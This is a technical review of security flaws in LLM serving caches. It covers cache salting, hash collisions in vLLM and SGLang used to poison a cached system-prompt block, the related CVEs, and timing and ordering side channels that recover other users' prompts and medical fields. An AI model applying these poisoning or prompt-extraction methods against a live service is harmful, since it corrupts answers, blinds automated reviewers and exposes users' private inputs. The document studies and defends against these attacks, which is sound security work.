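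How secret the salt must be depends on who sets it. vLLM accepts the salt as a field in the request. If users can fill in that field, an attacker who learns a victim's salt can use it to read the victim's part of the cache. If a gateway sets the salt from the user's login and overwrites any value the user supplied, the salts must differ between users but don't need to be secret.

A salt also can't separate people who share it, and tenants with different salts still compete for the same memory. An attacker who notices that the server has evicted their entries learns that other people are using the server, but not what they are asking.

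### Embeddings as fuzzy hashes

The argument against similarity keys starts from the avalanche effect, a property of good hash functions in which a small change in the input changes the output drastically and unpredictably. In its strict form, flipping one input bit flips each output bit with probability one half. Changing one letter of a prompt therefore changes about 128 of the 256 bits of its SHA-256 hash, and the new hash has no visible relation to the old one.

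An embedding model, by contrast, must give similar questions nearby vectors. Otherwise, the semantic cache couldn't reuse the answer to "How do I reset my password?" for "I forgot my password, how can I change it?" Zhang and colleagues describe the embedding as a fuzzy hash, designed to give similar inputs the same key. Each stored question thus covers a region of the embedding space. Lowering the similarity threshold enlarges that region, so the cache matches more paraphrases but can also match more questions that need a different answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a semantic cache has to trade collision resistance for hits, which makes it inherently vulnerable.

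They apply the same argument to semantic KV caches, a research design that reuses KV data between prompts with similar meanings. Such a cache can divide the embedding space with a set of random planes and record which side of each plane a vector lies on. Two prompts match if their records are identical, as with an exact key, but similar prompts can still match because nearby vectors usually fall on the same side of a plane. For two vectors at an angle θ (in radians), the probability of this is 1 − θ/π per plane. Two prompts with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 26 degrees apart, so they agree on one plane with probability 0.86 and on all of eight planes with probability 0.29. For vectors at right angles, the probability of agreeing on all eight is 0.004. Testing keys for equality therefore does not make a cache safe if similar prompts tend to produce the same key.

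The fuzzy-hash argument shows that embeddings lack the avalanche effect, the property that makes hashes trustworthy, but it doesn't quite prove that an attacker can find collisions. A perfect embedding model would place all paraphrases of a question close together and every other text far from them, so it would never produce a false match even though it had no avalanche effect.

The embedding space is also very large. Small embedding models commonly produce vectors of 384 numbers. In a space with that many dimensions, a random direction has about a 10^-87 chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given one, which is smaller than the chance of hitting a given SHA-256 key at random. Real embeddings crowd into part of the space, so unrelated texts are closer together than this suggests, but the size of the matching region still doesn't seem to be the main problem.

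The bigger problem with similarity keys is that an attacker can tell when a guess is getting closer. Changing a word raises or lowers the embedding's similarity score, and the attacker can keep the changes that raise it, whereas a failed attempt to match a SHA-256 key gives no information about what to try next. If a public embedding model behaves similarly to the target's, the attacker can use its scores instead. Zhang and colleagues searched this way, with a limit of 1,000 steps, and found matches for most of the questions they tried. Their claim of inherent vulnerability therefore depends partly on an observation about today's embedding models that nobody has yet proved as a theorem.

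Salting doesn't work for similarity keys as it does for exact keys. Addagada writes that "no choice of salt makes two embeddings less similar," although adding text to a prompt does move its vector a little. Zhang and colleagues tried adding a secret string of five tokens, the same for all users, to make an attacker's practice on a public model less accurate, but most of the attacks still worked.

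Combining the similarity test with an exact one does work. The cache then returns an entry only if it belongs to the same user and passes the threshold, so an attacker's entry can't reach anyone else, however close its embedding is to their questions. But users also stop getting hits from other people's questions, which semantic caches depend on.

### A lower bound on false hits

Zhang and colleagues also give a formal result, Lemma 3.1. Take a cached answer and the stream of queries that arrive after it. Let Pr[correct] be the share of queries for which that answer would be right, whether or not the cache returns it, and Pr[hit] the share for which the cache does return it. Then

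Pr[wrong | hit] ≥ 1 − Pr[correct] / Pr[hit]

The proof only requires counting. Suppose 1,000 queries arrive, the cached answer is right for 20 of them (2%), and the cache returns it for 50 (5%). At most 20 of the 50 hits can be right, so at least 30, or 60%, are false. If the cache also fails to return the answer for five of the 20 queries it is right for, 35 of the 50 hits are false.

The bound is useful only when hits outnumber the queries that the answer suits. If the cache in this example had returned the answer just 15 times, the formula would give 1 − 20/15, or −33%, and anywhere from none to all of those hits could be wrong.

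The lemma shows that a cache must make mistakes if it returns an answer more often than the answer is right. The proof doesn't involve embeddings or similarity, and the lemma would hold equally for a cache that returned answers at random, so it adds little support to the claim that locality causes collisions.

Real caches can make many more mistakes than the lemma requires. In *InstCache*'s test of GPTCache, 15.4% of all queries got a correct hit at a threshold of 0.9, so a suitable answer was available for at least that share of queries. At a threshold of 0.95, the hit rate was 17.68%. If the same answers were available in both runs, the lemma requires at most 1 − 15.4/17.68, or about 13%, of the hits in the second run to be false. The test found that 33.55% were false.

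The lemma is also about ordinary traffic, not requests crafted by an attacker. A cache that never confuses two questions from real users might still confuse one of them with a strange text constructed to match it. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests of GPTCache, none of the benign questions hit a planted entry in the control run, but more than 80% did when the attackers had optimised the text of those entries.

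## Source-code analysis and collision tests of prefix and image caches

The safety argument for exact keys holds only if the software converts every input to bytes correctly and hashes those bytes with a strong function. In *Cache Me, Catch You*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Wu, Ying and colleagues examined ten open-source projects. Seven had a prefix cache, and six of those failed at one step or the other. The researchers then constructed colliding inputs for vLLM and SGLang, attacking only servers they had set up themselves. They reported their findings to seven projects, and six confirmed them.

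### Four rules for a safe cache

All these caches follow the same steps, which the paper writes as two formulas:

k = H(S(d, m), id)
v = F(R(k, K), V)

The server first serialises the input d and its metadata m, which means turning them into a string of bytes, S(d, m). For an image, d is the pixel data and m includes the width and height. A function H, either a hash or an embedding model, derives the cache key k from those bytes and an optional identifier for the tenant, id. R looks for a matching key among the stored keys K, and F fetches the value v that belongs to it from the stored values V. An error at any step can give a user the wrong entry, so Wu, Ying and colleagues propose four rules:

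| Rule | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sound serialisation | Two inputs produce the same bytes only if they are equivalent | The bytes leave out an image's width and height |
| Separate namespaces | Different tenants get different keys | The key covers only the prompt |
| Collision-resistant hashing | Two different byte strings have a negligible chance of getting the same key | An attacker can run the hash function backwards |
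| Safe retrieval | The cache returns an entry only on a match that satisfies the other rules | A semantic cache matches two questions that need different answers |

The paper's formula for sound serialisation is slightly too weak. It requires d₁ and d₂ to be equivalent whenever S(d₁, m₁) = S(d₂, m₂). But two images with the same pixel data d can look different because their metadata m differ, so the rule must also cover m, as it does in the paper's examples.

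Some tokenizers break this rule by replacing every character they don't recognise with the same "unknown" token, so two different texts can become the same token sequence. This is harmless in a prefix cache because the model would receive identical tokens even without the cache.

For semantic caches, safe retrieval is more a goal than a test, because the rule doesn't specify how similar two questions must be.

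### Which projects broke which rule

| Project | Prefix-cache hash | Image hash | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Python's built-in hash | BLAKE3 | Collision-resistant hashing (text), sound serialisation (images) |
| SGLang | None (radix tree) | Shortened SHA-256, or xxHash on the GPU | Collision-resistant hashing and sound serialisation (images) |
| AIBrix | xxHash | None listed | Collision-resistant hashing |
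| LMDeploy | Python's built-in hash | None listed | Collision-resistant hashing |
| rtp-llm (Alibaba) | Jenkins hash | None listed | Collision-resistant hashing |
| TGI | xxHash | None listed | Collision-resistant hashing |
| TensorRT-LLM | A variant of FNV | SHA-256 | None found |
| GPTCache, ModelCache, LangChain | None | None | Safe retrieval |

The survey does not assess whether individual projects use separate namespaces. According to Addagada, serving engines compute cache keys from the tokens alone, so they do not separate namespaces by default.

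The researchers assessed AIBrix, LMDeploy, rtp-llm and TGI by reading their code and ran no attacks on them. These four engines used hash functions that aren't designed to stop anyone from constructing collisions, which is a good reason to replace those functions. But an engine can use a weak hash safely if it compares the tokens themselves after the hashes match. TensorRT-LLM's hash is also non-cryptographic, yet the survey lists its prefix cache as not vulnerable to collisions and gives no reason.

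GPTCache's weakness was its similarity matching, which Wu, Ying and colleagues exploited in separate tests without needing a hash collision.

### How Python 3.12 made vLLM's hashes predictable

Python's built-in hash function is meant for fast lookups inside a program. It hashes whole numbers using simple arithmetic with no secret, and it hashes a fixed sequence of numbers by combining their hashes in reversible steps. Python mixes a random value, chosen each time a program starts, into the hashes of text strings but not those of numbers. Its developers added this protection after attackers found that they could overload servers with colliding strings.

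vLLM converted text to token numbers before hashing it, so the protection for strings did not apply. Each block's hash covered the token numbers and the previous block's hash, which is also a number. The first block has no predecessor, so vLLM used Python's empty value, None, in that position.

Up to Python 3.11, the hash of None depended on its memory address, which operating systems normally randomise each time a program starts. vLLM's hashes therefore differed from one server process to the next. Python 3.12 replaced the address with a fixed constant to make programs behave more reproducibly. As a result, every vLLM server running on Python 3.12 computed the same hashes for the same tokens, and an attacker could compute them on their own machine. The advisory for the flaw, OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), describes the fix as restoring the behaviour of earlier Python versions.

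An attacker who can predict a block's hash still has to find another block with the same hash. For a well-behaved 64-bit hash, that would take nearly 600 years at a billion attempts a second. If the hash function is reversible, the attacker can use a meet-in-the-middle search, which computes forwards from the start of the block and backwards from the desired hash, then looks for a value that appears in both sets of results. This reduces the number of attempts to roughly its square root. Wu, Ying and colleagues found a collision in about 30 minutes using two ordinary CPU cores and 128 GB of memory, at an estimated cost of about $0.05 at Amazon's cloud prices.

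### Replacing one block of a system prompt

The main test ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on vLLM 0.6.4 and Python 3.12, using one NVIDIA 3090 graphics card. The researchers chose xAI's published system prompt for Grok 3 as a realistic target. The 58th block of this prompt contains the current date. They wrote a different 16-token block, in which 12 tokens made a false statement about the name of a software package and the other four were filler that gave the block the same hash as the 58th block. Once the server had cached the false block, it reused that block for requests containing the genuine system prompt.

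The date matters because ordinary requests normally keep the correct block of a popular prompt in the cache. The attacker's colliding text then hits that block, so the server computes nothing new to store.

A date in the prompt removes this protection once a day. At midnight the date block gets new tokens and a new hash, which changes the hash of every later block. The cache has no entries under the new keys until somebody sends the new prompt. An attacker can therefore submit the colliding block for tomorrow's date a few minutes before midnight, late enough that the server doesn't evict it before the first real request of the day matches it. Ordinary traffic then keeps the false block in the cache, potentially until the date changes again. According to Wu, Ying and colleagues, the chat services of OpenAI, Kimi and Qwen also put the date in their system prompts.

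The researchers ran this test on their own server, using Grok's text with another company's model, so it doesn't show that Grok itself was vulnerable. Their survey also lists xAI as a user of SGLang, whose radix tree compares tokens directly.

The attacker must also know the exact system prompt, at least up to the end of the targeted block, because each hash depends on all the text before it. One unknown word near the beginning, such as the user's name, would stop the attack. Many companies keep their prompts secret, though attackers sometimes extract them. On a large service, the attacker would also have to plant the block on every server with its own cache before a real user's request reached that server. Wu, Ying and colleagues assume unlimited requests and acknowledge that rate limits would reduce the opportunity for attack.

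### Why the answer is a mixture of two prompts

After a false cache hit, the model uses keys and values from the attacker's text for the replaced block, but the tokens after that block and their queries are still the victim's. The hit therefore doesn't make the model answer exactly as it would have answered the attacker.

This is true even when the cache holds the whole prompt. The engine must process the last token of the current prompt again because it needs that token's query to predict the next token. Wu, Ying and colleagues explain that if the victim's last token differs from the attacker's, the answer can differ markedly from what either prompt would have produced alone.

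In the Grok test, the model processed the rest of the system prompt and the user's question correctly, with the false sentence as an extra instruction. The false block also affects the blocks that follow. When the server first computes their keys and values, it includes attention to the false block, then stores the results under the hashes of the genuine text.

The reported 100% success rate measures cache hits. The researchers checked the model's answers by searching for the false package name, but they don't report how often it appeared. Each block holds only 12 tokens of the attacker's message, next to four tokens of nonsense, and a model might well ignore the message. Replacing several blocks would give more room, but each would need a separate search.

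Collisions also made automated reviewers miss content. In two tests, an LLM reviewing code overlooked a dangerous line of a kind it otherwise flagged. In a third, an image filter passed a picture that it blocked when the cache was empty. These were single demonstrations without success rates. In one of the code tests, both colliding blocks were in the same prompt. Separate caches for each user would not prevent such a collision, so operators need a collision-resistant hash as well as isolation between tenants.

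### Repairing the prefix hash

vLLM's first repair, in version 0.7.2 of February 2025, was to start the chain of hashes from a random value that changes each time the server starts. This costs almost nothing, and it makes collisions computed in advance useless. The function itself stayed the same, so an attacker who learned the starting value could go back to the 30-minute search.

Without that value, an attacker has to send messages and hope for a collision. Wu, Ying and colleagues estimate how many messages this would take for a server that holds 50,000 messages of 400 tokens. Each message has 400/16 = 25 blocks, so the cache holds 50,000 × 25 = 1,250,000 hashes. Every new message adds 25 attempts to match any one of them, and a 64-bit hash has 2^64 possible values. The expected number of messages is

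2^64 / (25 × 1,250,000) ≈ 5.9 × 10^11 ≈ 2^39

The paper rounds this up to 2^40 and estimates that sending that many messages to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would cost about $88 million. Without the rounding, the cost would be about $47 million, still far more than the attack is likely to be worth. OSV's advisory gives a rate of one collision per trillion requests, which is what the same formula produces for 300-token messages.

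Even this estimate understates the difficulty of a useful attack, because it counts a match with any stored block. Matching one particular block would take about 7 × 10^17 messages. A match with a stored block also doesn't poison the cache by itself, because the attacker's request receives someone else's KV data. To exploit the match, the attacker would have to notice it, wait for the server to evict the genuine block, and then send the colliding text again.

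However, the estimate assumes that Python's hash behaves like a random function. The hash was not designed to resist attacks, so there may be shortcuts that work without knowing the starting value.

A random starting value is also awkward for a service with many servers. Servers that share cached data must all use the same value, so the operator has to distribute it and keep it secret. A server that restarts with a new value can no longer find entries it saved to outside storage. The AIBrix project faced this problem because it manages clusters. In *Vllm aibrix 0.2.0 prefix cache reuse*, a vulnerability report on AIBrix's xxHash keys, kexinoh (2025) recommended secret seeds that the whole cluster could share, rather than a copy of vLLM's repair.

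A cryptographic hash avoids the problem, because it resists collisions even when the attacker knows exactly how the server computes it. vLLM offered SHA-256 from version 0.8.3, but operators had to turn it on themselves until version 0.11. vLLM's documentation at the time recommended it for anyone serving several tenants.

Concern about speed caused the delay, though SHA-256 added little time in tests. In *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a discussion on vLLM's forum, the developer who proposed the change timed both functions on 50,000 tokens with an Apple M2 processor. Python's hash took 0.83 milliseconds and SHA-256 took 3.64. vLLM's estimate was higher, at 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token, or about 6 milliseconds for 50,000 tokens. For the 2,119-token prefix in Addagada's timing test, even 200 nanoseconds per token would add only 0.4 milliseconds to a cached response that took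 32.8.

With SHA-256, vLLM can still miss the cache when a hit would have been correct. By default, it serialises each block with Python's pickle format before hashing it. Different versions of Python or vLLM may produce different bytes for the same block, so servers running different versions may fail to share cache entries. This wastes computation but never returns the wrong data. An alternative setting uses CBOR, a standard format that produces the same bytes on every server.

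### Pictures with the same bytes

vLLM's image flaw required no search at all. vLLM hashed images with BLAKE3, which is a cryptographic function, but passed it only the raw pixel bytes supplied by a common Python image library. These bytes list the pixels row by row and leave out the picture's width and height. Six pixels a, b, c, d, e and f could form two rows (abc, def) or three (ab, cd, ef). Both pictures have the same bytes, so every hash function gives them the same key.

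Changing a photograph's dimensions in this way usually makes it unrecognisable, which limits what an attacker can do with it. An attacker has more freedom with some image formats, where each pixel is a number that refers to a colour in a palette. The library's pixel bytes contain these numbers but not the palette, so two different, clear pictures can have the same pixel bytes if their palettes differ.

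Video has the same weakness because it is an array with several dimensions, and its raw bytes don't show the length of each. Audio was safe because vLLM loads it as a single sequence of numbers. Wu, Ying and colleagues found that other projects, including Apple's ml-ferret and Hugging Face's diffusers, also identify images by these pixel bytes, but they don't demonstrate an attack on either.

They suggested converting every image to RGBA, a standard format that stores each pixel's red, green, blue and transparency values directly, and including the image's dimensions in the hash. vLLM made these changes, and TensorRT-LLM adopted the new serialisation method in full. The paper reports no timings, but the extra work should be modest. The dimensions add a few bytes, and an RGBA image uses four bytes per pixel, whereas a palette image typically uses one and an ordinary colour image three.

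The later code in vLLM's reference documentation hashes an image's pixel data along with its colour mode, dimensions and any palette. When the server still has the original file, the code hashes the file's bytes instead. Two copies of a picture saved with different compression settings then get different keys, so the server may process the same picture twice, but two different pictures won't share a key unless somebody breaks the hash function.

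The one exception is that if an image has an identifier of a special type attached, vLLM uses that identifier as the key and ignores the image's contents. This appears to be a convenience for applications that keep track of their own images, and it is safe only if they never give two images the same identifier. vLLM's default hash for images is still BLAKE3, with SHA-256 and SHA-512 as options.

### SGLang's shortened image hashes

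SGLang's radix tree avoids hash collisions for text but relies on a hash for images. The engine represents each image in the token sequence by a number derived from the image's hash and compares that number like any other token. Token numbers can't be as large as a SHA-256 hash, so SGLang kept only the remainder after dividing the hash by 2^30, which left about 1.07 billion possible values. An ordinary computer can easily find two images with the same value, which takes around 2^15 (33,000) attempts, or an image that matches a given one, which takes about a billion.

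SGLang later added a separate cache for processed images, with hashes truncated to 64 bits. Wu, Ying and colleagues also produced a collision in this cache by altering the last few pixels of an image. The image cache is easier to attack than the radix tree because it checks only the image, while the radix tree also requires the text before the image to match. For data already on the GPU, SGLang used a simplified xxHash that is reversible, so an attacker could construct a match directly.

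In 2026 a user reported further problems with the image cache. According to VulDB's *sgl-project/ sglang 0.5.11 Cache Poisoning*, the 64-bit hashes covered only the raw bytes of the processed data and left out its dimensions, its number format and the boundaries between items. As in vLLM, two different inputs could therefore have the same hash without anyone searching for a collision, and a longer hash would not prevent this.

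The 30-bit value is still in use. NVIDIA's *SGLang Multimodal*, which explains how the company's Dynamo software routes requests to SGLang 0.5.21, gives the formula for the image token as a constant plus the remainder modulo 2^30. A value this short can cause errors even without an attacker. On a service that puts the same instructions before every picture, there would be roughly a 5% chance that at least two of 10,000 cached pictures collide.

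VulDB's *LMCache 729ff73 Cache poisoning* describes LMCache code that reduced image identifiers to 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 values. With 256 pictures, the expected number of colliding pairs is about 0.5, so a busy service could easily reuse data from the wrong picture by accident.

### The official records

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, the standard public list of security flaws, includes the two vLLM flaws and the flaw in SGLang's image hashes. Their severity scores, on a scale of 0 to 10, are only roughly comparable because the vLLM scores use version 3.1 of the scoring system and the SGLang score uses version 4.0.

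| Record | Flaw | Affected versions | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-25183 | Predictable prefix hashes in vLLM | All before 0.7.2 | 2.6 (low) |
| CVE-2025-46722 | Image hashes without dimensions or palette in vLLM | 0.7.0 to before 0.9.0 | 4.2 (medium) |
| CVE-2026-10775 | Shortened and incomplete image hashes in SGLang | Up to 0.5.11 | 1.1 (low) |

The prefix flaw scored low because the attack was judged to be complex, to need some action by the victim and to do limited damage to integrity. The 30-minute search suggests that the computation is easy, but an attacker must still know the prompt and get into the cache before anyone else. NIST's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* lists no workaround, so operators had to upgrade.

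OSV's record of the image flaw, *GHSA-c65p-x677-fgj6* (2025), is harder to reconcile with the tests. It rates the flaw's effect on integrity as none, although the flaw could make an image filter return a false result. It also lists vLLM 0.7.0 as the first affected version, while Wu, Ying and colleagues report testing 0.6.4. Either they ran the image test on a later version, or the advisory's range of affected versions is too narrow.

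OSV's *CVE-2026-10775* (2026) describes a difficult attack on SGLang that requires local access and causes a denial of service. The underlying report describes a broader problem: anyone who can submit images may cause other users to receive results for the wrong input. The record, last modified in late October 2026, still describes the fix as awaiting acceptance, though that note may be out of date.

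A vLLM operator needs version 0.9.0 or later to have both of that engine's repairs.

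## Experiments on reading other users' prompts through timing

A prefix-cache hit can shorten the time to first token (TTFT) by more than a tenth of a second. In Addagada's August 2026 test of vLLM 0.26.0 on an A100, a cached prefix of 2,119 tokens cut TTFT from 149.6 to 32.8 milliseconds. A cached prefix of 1,447 tokens saved less work, so TTFT fell by less, from 104.1 to 38.7 milliseconds.

In tests like this, a request meant to miss the cache may match something left over from an earlier trial. To prevent this, Addagada began each such request with different text, and the server's counters showed that only 0.7% of the lookups were hits. The times also come from the server's counters, so they exclude the network delays a real attacker would face. A second test used another engine, llama.cpp, on an Apple M4 chip. With a 781-token prefix, TTFT was 1,861 milliseconds on a miss and 173 on a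 hit, so the gap isn't unique to vLLM.

An attacker who guesses a prompt piece by piece has to detect a much smaller difference. Addagada's saving on 2,119 tokens works out at about 0.055 milliseconds per token, or 0.9 milliseconds per 16-token block. Song and colleagues reached a similar figure from the hardware's specifications. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion arithmetic operations to process one token, and an A100 can perform up to 312 trillion a second:

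t_miss ≈ (2 × 7 × 10^9) / (312 × 10^12) s ≈ 0.045 ms

Loading a token's KV data from memory takes less than a hundredth of the time needed to compute it. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a cache miss adds about 0.45 milliseconds per token.

### From a delay to an answer

An attacker who knows how another user's cached prompt begins can send that beginning followed by a guess at the next token. The delay shows whether the guess is correct, and if it is, the attacker moves on to the token after it. The attacker usually uses an LLM on their own machine to generate likely guesses.

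Attacks that rely on TTFT work best on a lightly loaded server, because other traffic can hide the difference in timing between cache hits and misses. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) compared hits and misses on models with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. At one request per second, they could tell the two apart on every model except the smallest, if the shared prefix was long enough. The gap grew with model size and prefix length, and it shrank on a newer GPU that computed misses faster. At higher request rates, queueing delays made hits and misses nearly indistinguishable on all the models. These measurements count against Song and colleagues' expectation that simultaneous requests would widen the gap.

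The attacker's probes also enter the cache, so repeating a wrong guess produces a hit. The server may also evict the victim's prompt before the attacker has finished, partly because the guesses take up memory. The early studies handled these problems differently, which affects what each attack can steal.

### Recovering a system prompt one token at a time

Song and colleagues attacked a chatbot with a secret system prompt, running a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in SGLang 0.3.0 on two A100 GPUs. The attacker could send messages through the chatbot software, which put the system prompt in front of them, or send text directly to the model with nothing in front of it. The attack needs both routes because a normal message loads the system prompt into the cache, and a direct request then tests a guess about how the prompt begins. If the software added the system prompt to every request,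 the guess would always come after it, so the attacker couldn't test the prompt's contents.

To reduce noise, the researchers sent each guess alongside a reference request that ended in a rare token and was almost certain to miss, and compared the two delays. In a test on 4,000 hits and 4,000 misses, a single comparison detected 88% of the hits and wrongly reported a hit for 10% of the misses. When they made ten comparisons per guess and counted a hit only if more than five indicated one, detection rose to 99% and false alarms fell to 0.3%.

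Flushing the attacker's earlier guesses from the cache took about five seconds and worked in all 10,000 tests. This also removed the cached system prompt, but the attacker could get it cached again by sending the chatbot another message. An attacker can't do this with another user's one-off question, so the 99% figure applies better to system prompts than to private questions.

For the full attack, the researchers picked 200 victims from a collection of more than 350,000 synthetic system prompts and trained the guessing model on the rest. The latest version of their paper reports a token recovery rate of 89.0%, with a false-positive rate of 4%. Each recovered token took an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 queries. That is about 20 queries per guess, which matches ten comparisons of two requests each, so the count seems to omit the requests that flush the cache and reload the system prompt.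 If the attacker flushes the cache before every comparison, the flushing alone takes nearly five minutes per token.

A recovery rate of 89% per token rarely yields a whole prompt, because the attack stops at the first token it can't find within 80 guesses. If every token had an independent 89% chance of recovery, the attack would recover an average of about eight tokens (0.89/0.11) before stopping, and its chance of completing a 100-token prompt would be less than one in 100,000. In the experiment, the attack recovered an average of 11.58 tokens on the more successful half of the 200 prompts. The longest run was 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries. Song and colleagues attribute the limit mainly to their guessing model, which they trained for only a few hours on one GPU, and not to the timing test.

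### Reading the order of the answers

PromptPeek, an attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues presented at NDSS in 2025, relies on the order in which SGLang serves requests rather than on measuring small delays. Under longest-prefix-match scheduling, SGLang's default at the time, a correct guess is served earlier than a wrong one because it matches one more token.

To detect the change in order, the attacker sends a batch of guesses between two groups of identical filler requests. Once the first fillers have run and entered the cache, the remaining fillers match as many tokens as a correct guess would. A correct guess therefore keeps its place among the fillers, while wrong guesses are answered after all the fillers. The attacker needs only the order in which the answers arrive to tell them apart.

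Some later work describes this attack incorrectly. Addagada, for instance, describes PromptPeek as recording TTFT for a list of likely prompts and comparing the pattern of delays with the victim's. Addagada's simulation tests that method, so its results for "PromptPeek" don't apply to the attack that Wu, Zhang and colleagues carried out.

In PromptPeek, the attacker also checks for eviction by testing whether one of their own earlier wrong guesses is still in the cache. If the server has evicted that guess, it has probably evicted the victim's older prompt too, so the attacker moves on to another prompt.

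The researchers ran PromptPeek against a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100 with 80 GB of memory. They tried three scenarios that differed in the attacker's prior knowledge, each on three sets of prompts: 180 from a prompt marketplace, 153 that assign the model a role, and 1,000 simple instructions. The last two columns of the table give results for the three sets in that order.

| What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants | Reported success | Prompts recovered in full | Guesses per token |
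|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the prompt | The whole prompt | 95% | 31%, 78%, 90% | 212, 126, 172 |
| The template | The user's input | 99% | 94%, 99%, 99.7% | 132, 68, 50 |
| The input and the answer | The template | 98% | About 55%, 98%, 99.5% | 59, 21, 18 |

The reported success rates count partial recoveries, which is why they look so much better than the next column for marketplace prompts. Those prompts contained typos, emojis and irregular layouts that the guessing model found hard to predict. (The figure of 55% is approximate because the paper's counts for that test add up to 190 prompts instead of 180.)

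The last column leaves out the filler requests. The server ran up to 16 requests at once, and the method needs more than 16 fillers both before and after the guesses. An attacker who sent one guess at a time, as in these tests, would need at least 34 fillers per guess, or more than 4,000 per token at 126 guesses per token. Sending 40 guesses together would reduce this to about one filler per guess.

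More than 90% of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but a few very hard ones raised the averages. The token "Frank", in a question about the Frankish Kingdom, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it. Names and other specific nouns tend to be the hardest to guess, and they are often what an attacker most wants. But an attacker who knows the template can recover even personal details in relatively few guesses. In one case, the attacker recovered a user's gender, age, weight and height in 60 guesses.

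Heavy traffic also weakened this attack, though for a different reason. The length of the recovered text held steady with up to 200 simulated users, who together sent fewer than one request a second. Beyond that, requests filled the GPU's memory and the server evicted the target sooner. The attack worked better on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model because that model stores less KV data per token. There, the attack recovered all 153 role prompts in full in every scenario.

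### Filling in a known form

vLLM's 16-token blocks rule out guessing one token at a time, but an attacker who knows an application's template can still guess a whole field. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, tested this on vLLM 0.6.2 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their imitation of a medical service asked for a patient's age, gender, disease history, symptoms, duration of illness and main complaint, and inserted the answers into a fixed prompt. The attacker guessed the fields in order and moved on to the next after each hit.

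The researchers estimated how much of a prompt the server had reused from a simple relation:

prefill time ∝ n × (n − k)

After calibration on 600 sample requests, the best method tested on 800-token prompts identified the exact number of cached blocks 86.34% of the time and was right 97.25% of the time about whether a field matched. Errors were usually between neighbouring block counts, so they mattered less when a field covered several blocks.

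To produce guesses, the researchers used 16,276 records extracted from real conversations between patients and doctors. They set aside 200 for testing and added another 200 test cases written by GPT-4. They then compared an attack without limits with one restricted to five minutes, 5,000 requests a minute and a cache of 250,000 tokens:

| Correctly recovered | Best result without limits | Best result with limits |
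|---|---|---|
| Disease history | 67.5% | 62% |
| Symptoms | 53.75% | 13.5% |
| All fields | 49% | 12.5% |

These results came from two guessing methods. A search through combinations of likely words gave the 62% and the three figures obtained without limits. In those unlimited runs, it averaged about 500,000 attempts and 22 hours per prompt. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical model, gave the 13.5% and 12.5% by using the fields already recovered to predict the next.

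Even the restricted results may overstate how well the attack works. Some test cases came from the same set of records the attacker learned from, and real patients may describe their symptoms less predictably. On the other hand, five minutes is a short time limit, since some servers keep cache entries for hours.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can't link a recovered prompt to a particular person, which they consider a serious limit on its practical use. Whether a prompt can be linked to someone depends on the application. Wu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a financial assistant's template might include the customer's name and account number. An attacker might also know that only one colleague uses a certain template.

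### Testing topics in a semantic cache

A hit in a semantic cache skips the model run entirely, so the timing difference is large and noise hardly matters. Zheng and colleagues distinguished hits from misses without error in their GPTCache tests. However, an attacker learns from a hit only that somebody asked something similar.

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could link a name to a medical condition, using GPTCache, LangChain and GPT-3.5-turbo. In each round, a simulated victim sent five requests. The target request asked for a meeting agenda about treating a named person for a specific condition. Of the other four, one had the same name but a different condition, one had the same condition but a different name, and two were unrelated. The attacker tried to detect the target request without knowing its exact wording.

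The attacker detected 407 of 500 target requests (81.4%) with one probe and 477 (95.4%) with five. The five probes, which the paper calls trials, were differently worded requests chosen to cover many possible phrasings without matching one another. Before each new round, the attacker cleared the cache by sending 1,000 unrelated requests.

The average false-alarm rate with five probes was 5.6%, which sounds low but includes the unrelated requests, where mistakes were rare. When the victim's request had the right name and the wrong condition, the attacker reported a match 15.2% of the time. Suppose an attacker knows that somebody has asked about Alice and considers ten conditions equally likely. After a hit for heart disease, the probability that the question really concerned heart disease would be

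(0.1 × 0.954) / (0.1 × 0.954 + 0.9 × 0.152) ≈ 41%

The hit raises the attacker's estimate from 10% to 41%, which is a real loss of privacy but far from proof.

Zheng and colleagues tried to detect the topics of other users' prompts rather than particular facts in them. They grouped 200,000 legal questions by meaning and sent representative questions from each group to GPTCache, with the similarity threshold at 0.9. Success ranged from 43% for infringement cases to 100% for traffic accidents, property disputes and demolition. Each figure comes from about 30 test questions, so differences of ten or twenty points between topics may be chance. Some hits may also have been misleading, since in *InstCache*'s test of GPTCache at the same threshold, nearly 30% of hits matched questions that needed different answers.

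### Fewer requests with a trained guesser

Most of the effort in reconstructing a prompt goes into a few hard tokens, so a better guessing model can make the attack take much less effort. In *OptiLeak*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such models for medicine and finance. Like PromptPeek, their attack detects cache hits from the order in which SGLang serves requests. It assumes that the attacker knows the victim's general field.

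The researchers first train the model on public questions and answers in that field. They then identify tokens that the model still ranks as unlikely and train it to prefer each of them to its own confident wrong guess. Attackers don't need to label the data themselves, because the model's mistakes show which tokens are hard.

The table gives the average number of requests per recovered token when the guesser was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card.

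| Test questions | Untrained guesser | After first stage | After both stages | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench (finance) | 240.81 | 20.81 | 19.29 | 12.48 times |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 628.50 | 220.85 | 208.72 | 3.0 times |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 41.99 | 26.37 | 21.60 | 1.9 times |

The 12.48-fold reduction is the best result and not a typical one. Nearly all of it came from the first stage, standard fine-tuning. Questions in FinanceBench follow consistent patterns that a model can learn quickly. The test set was also probably small, since every reported success rate on it is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 prompts.

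Training still raised the attack's success rate on that set from 2% to 90%, with at most 1,000 requests per prompt. The rate rose from 37.3% to 55.3% on MedQA and from 3% to 31% on PubMedQA.

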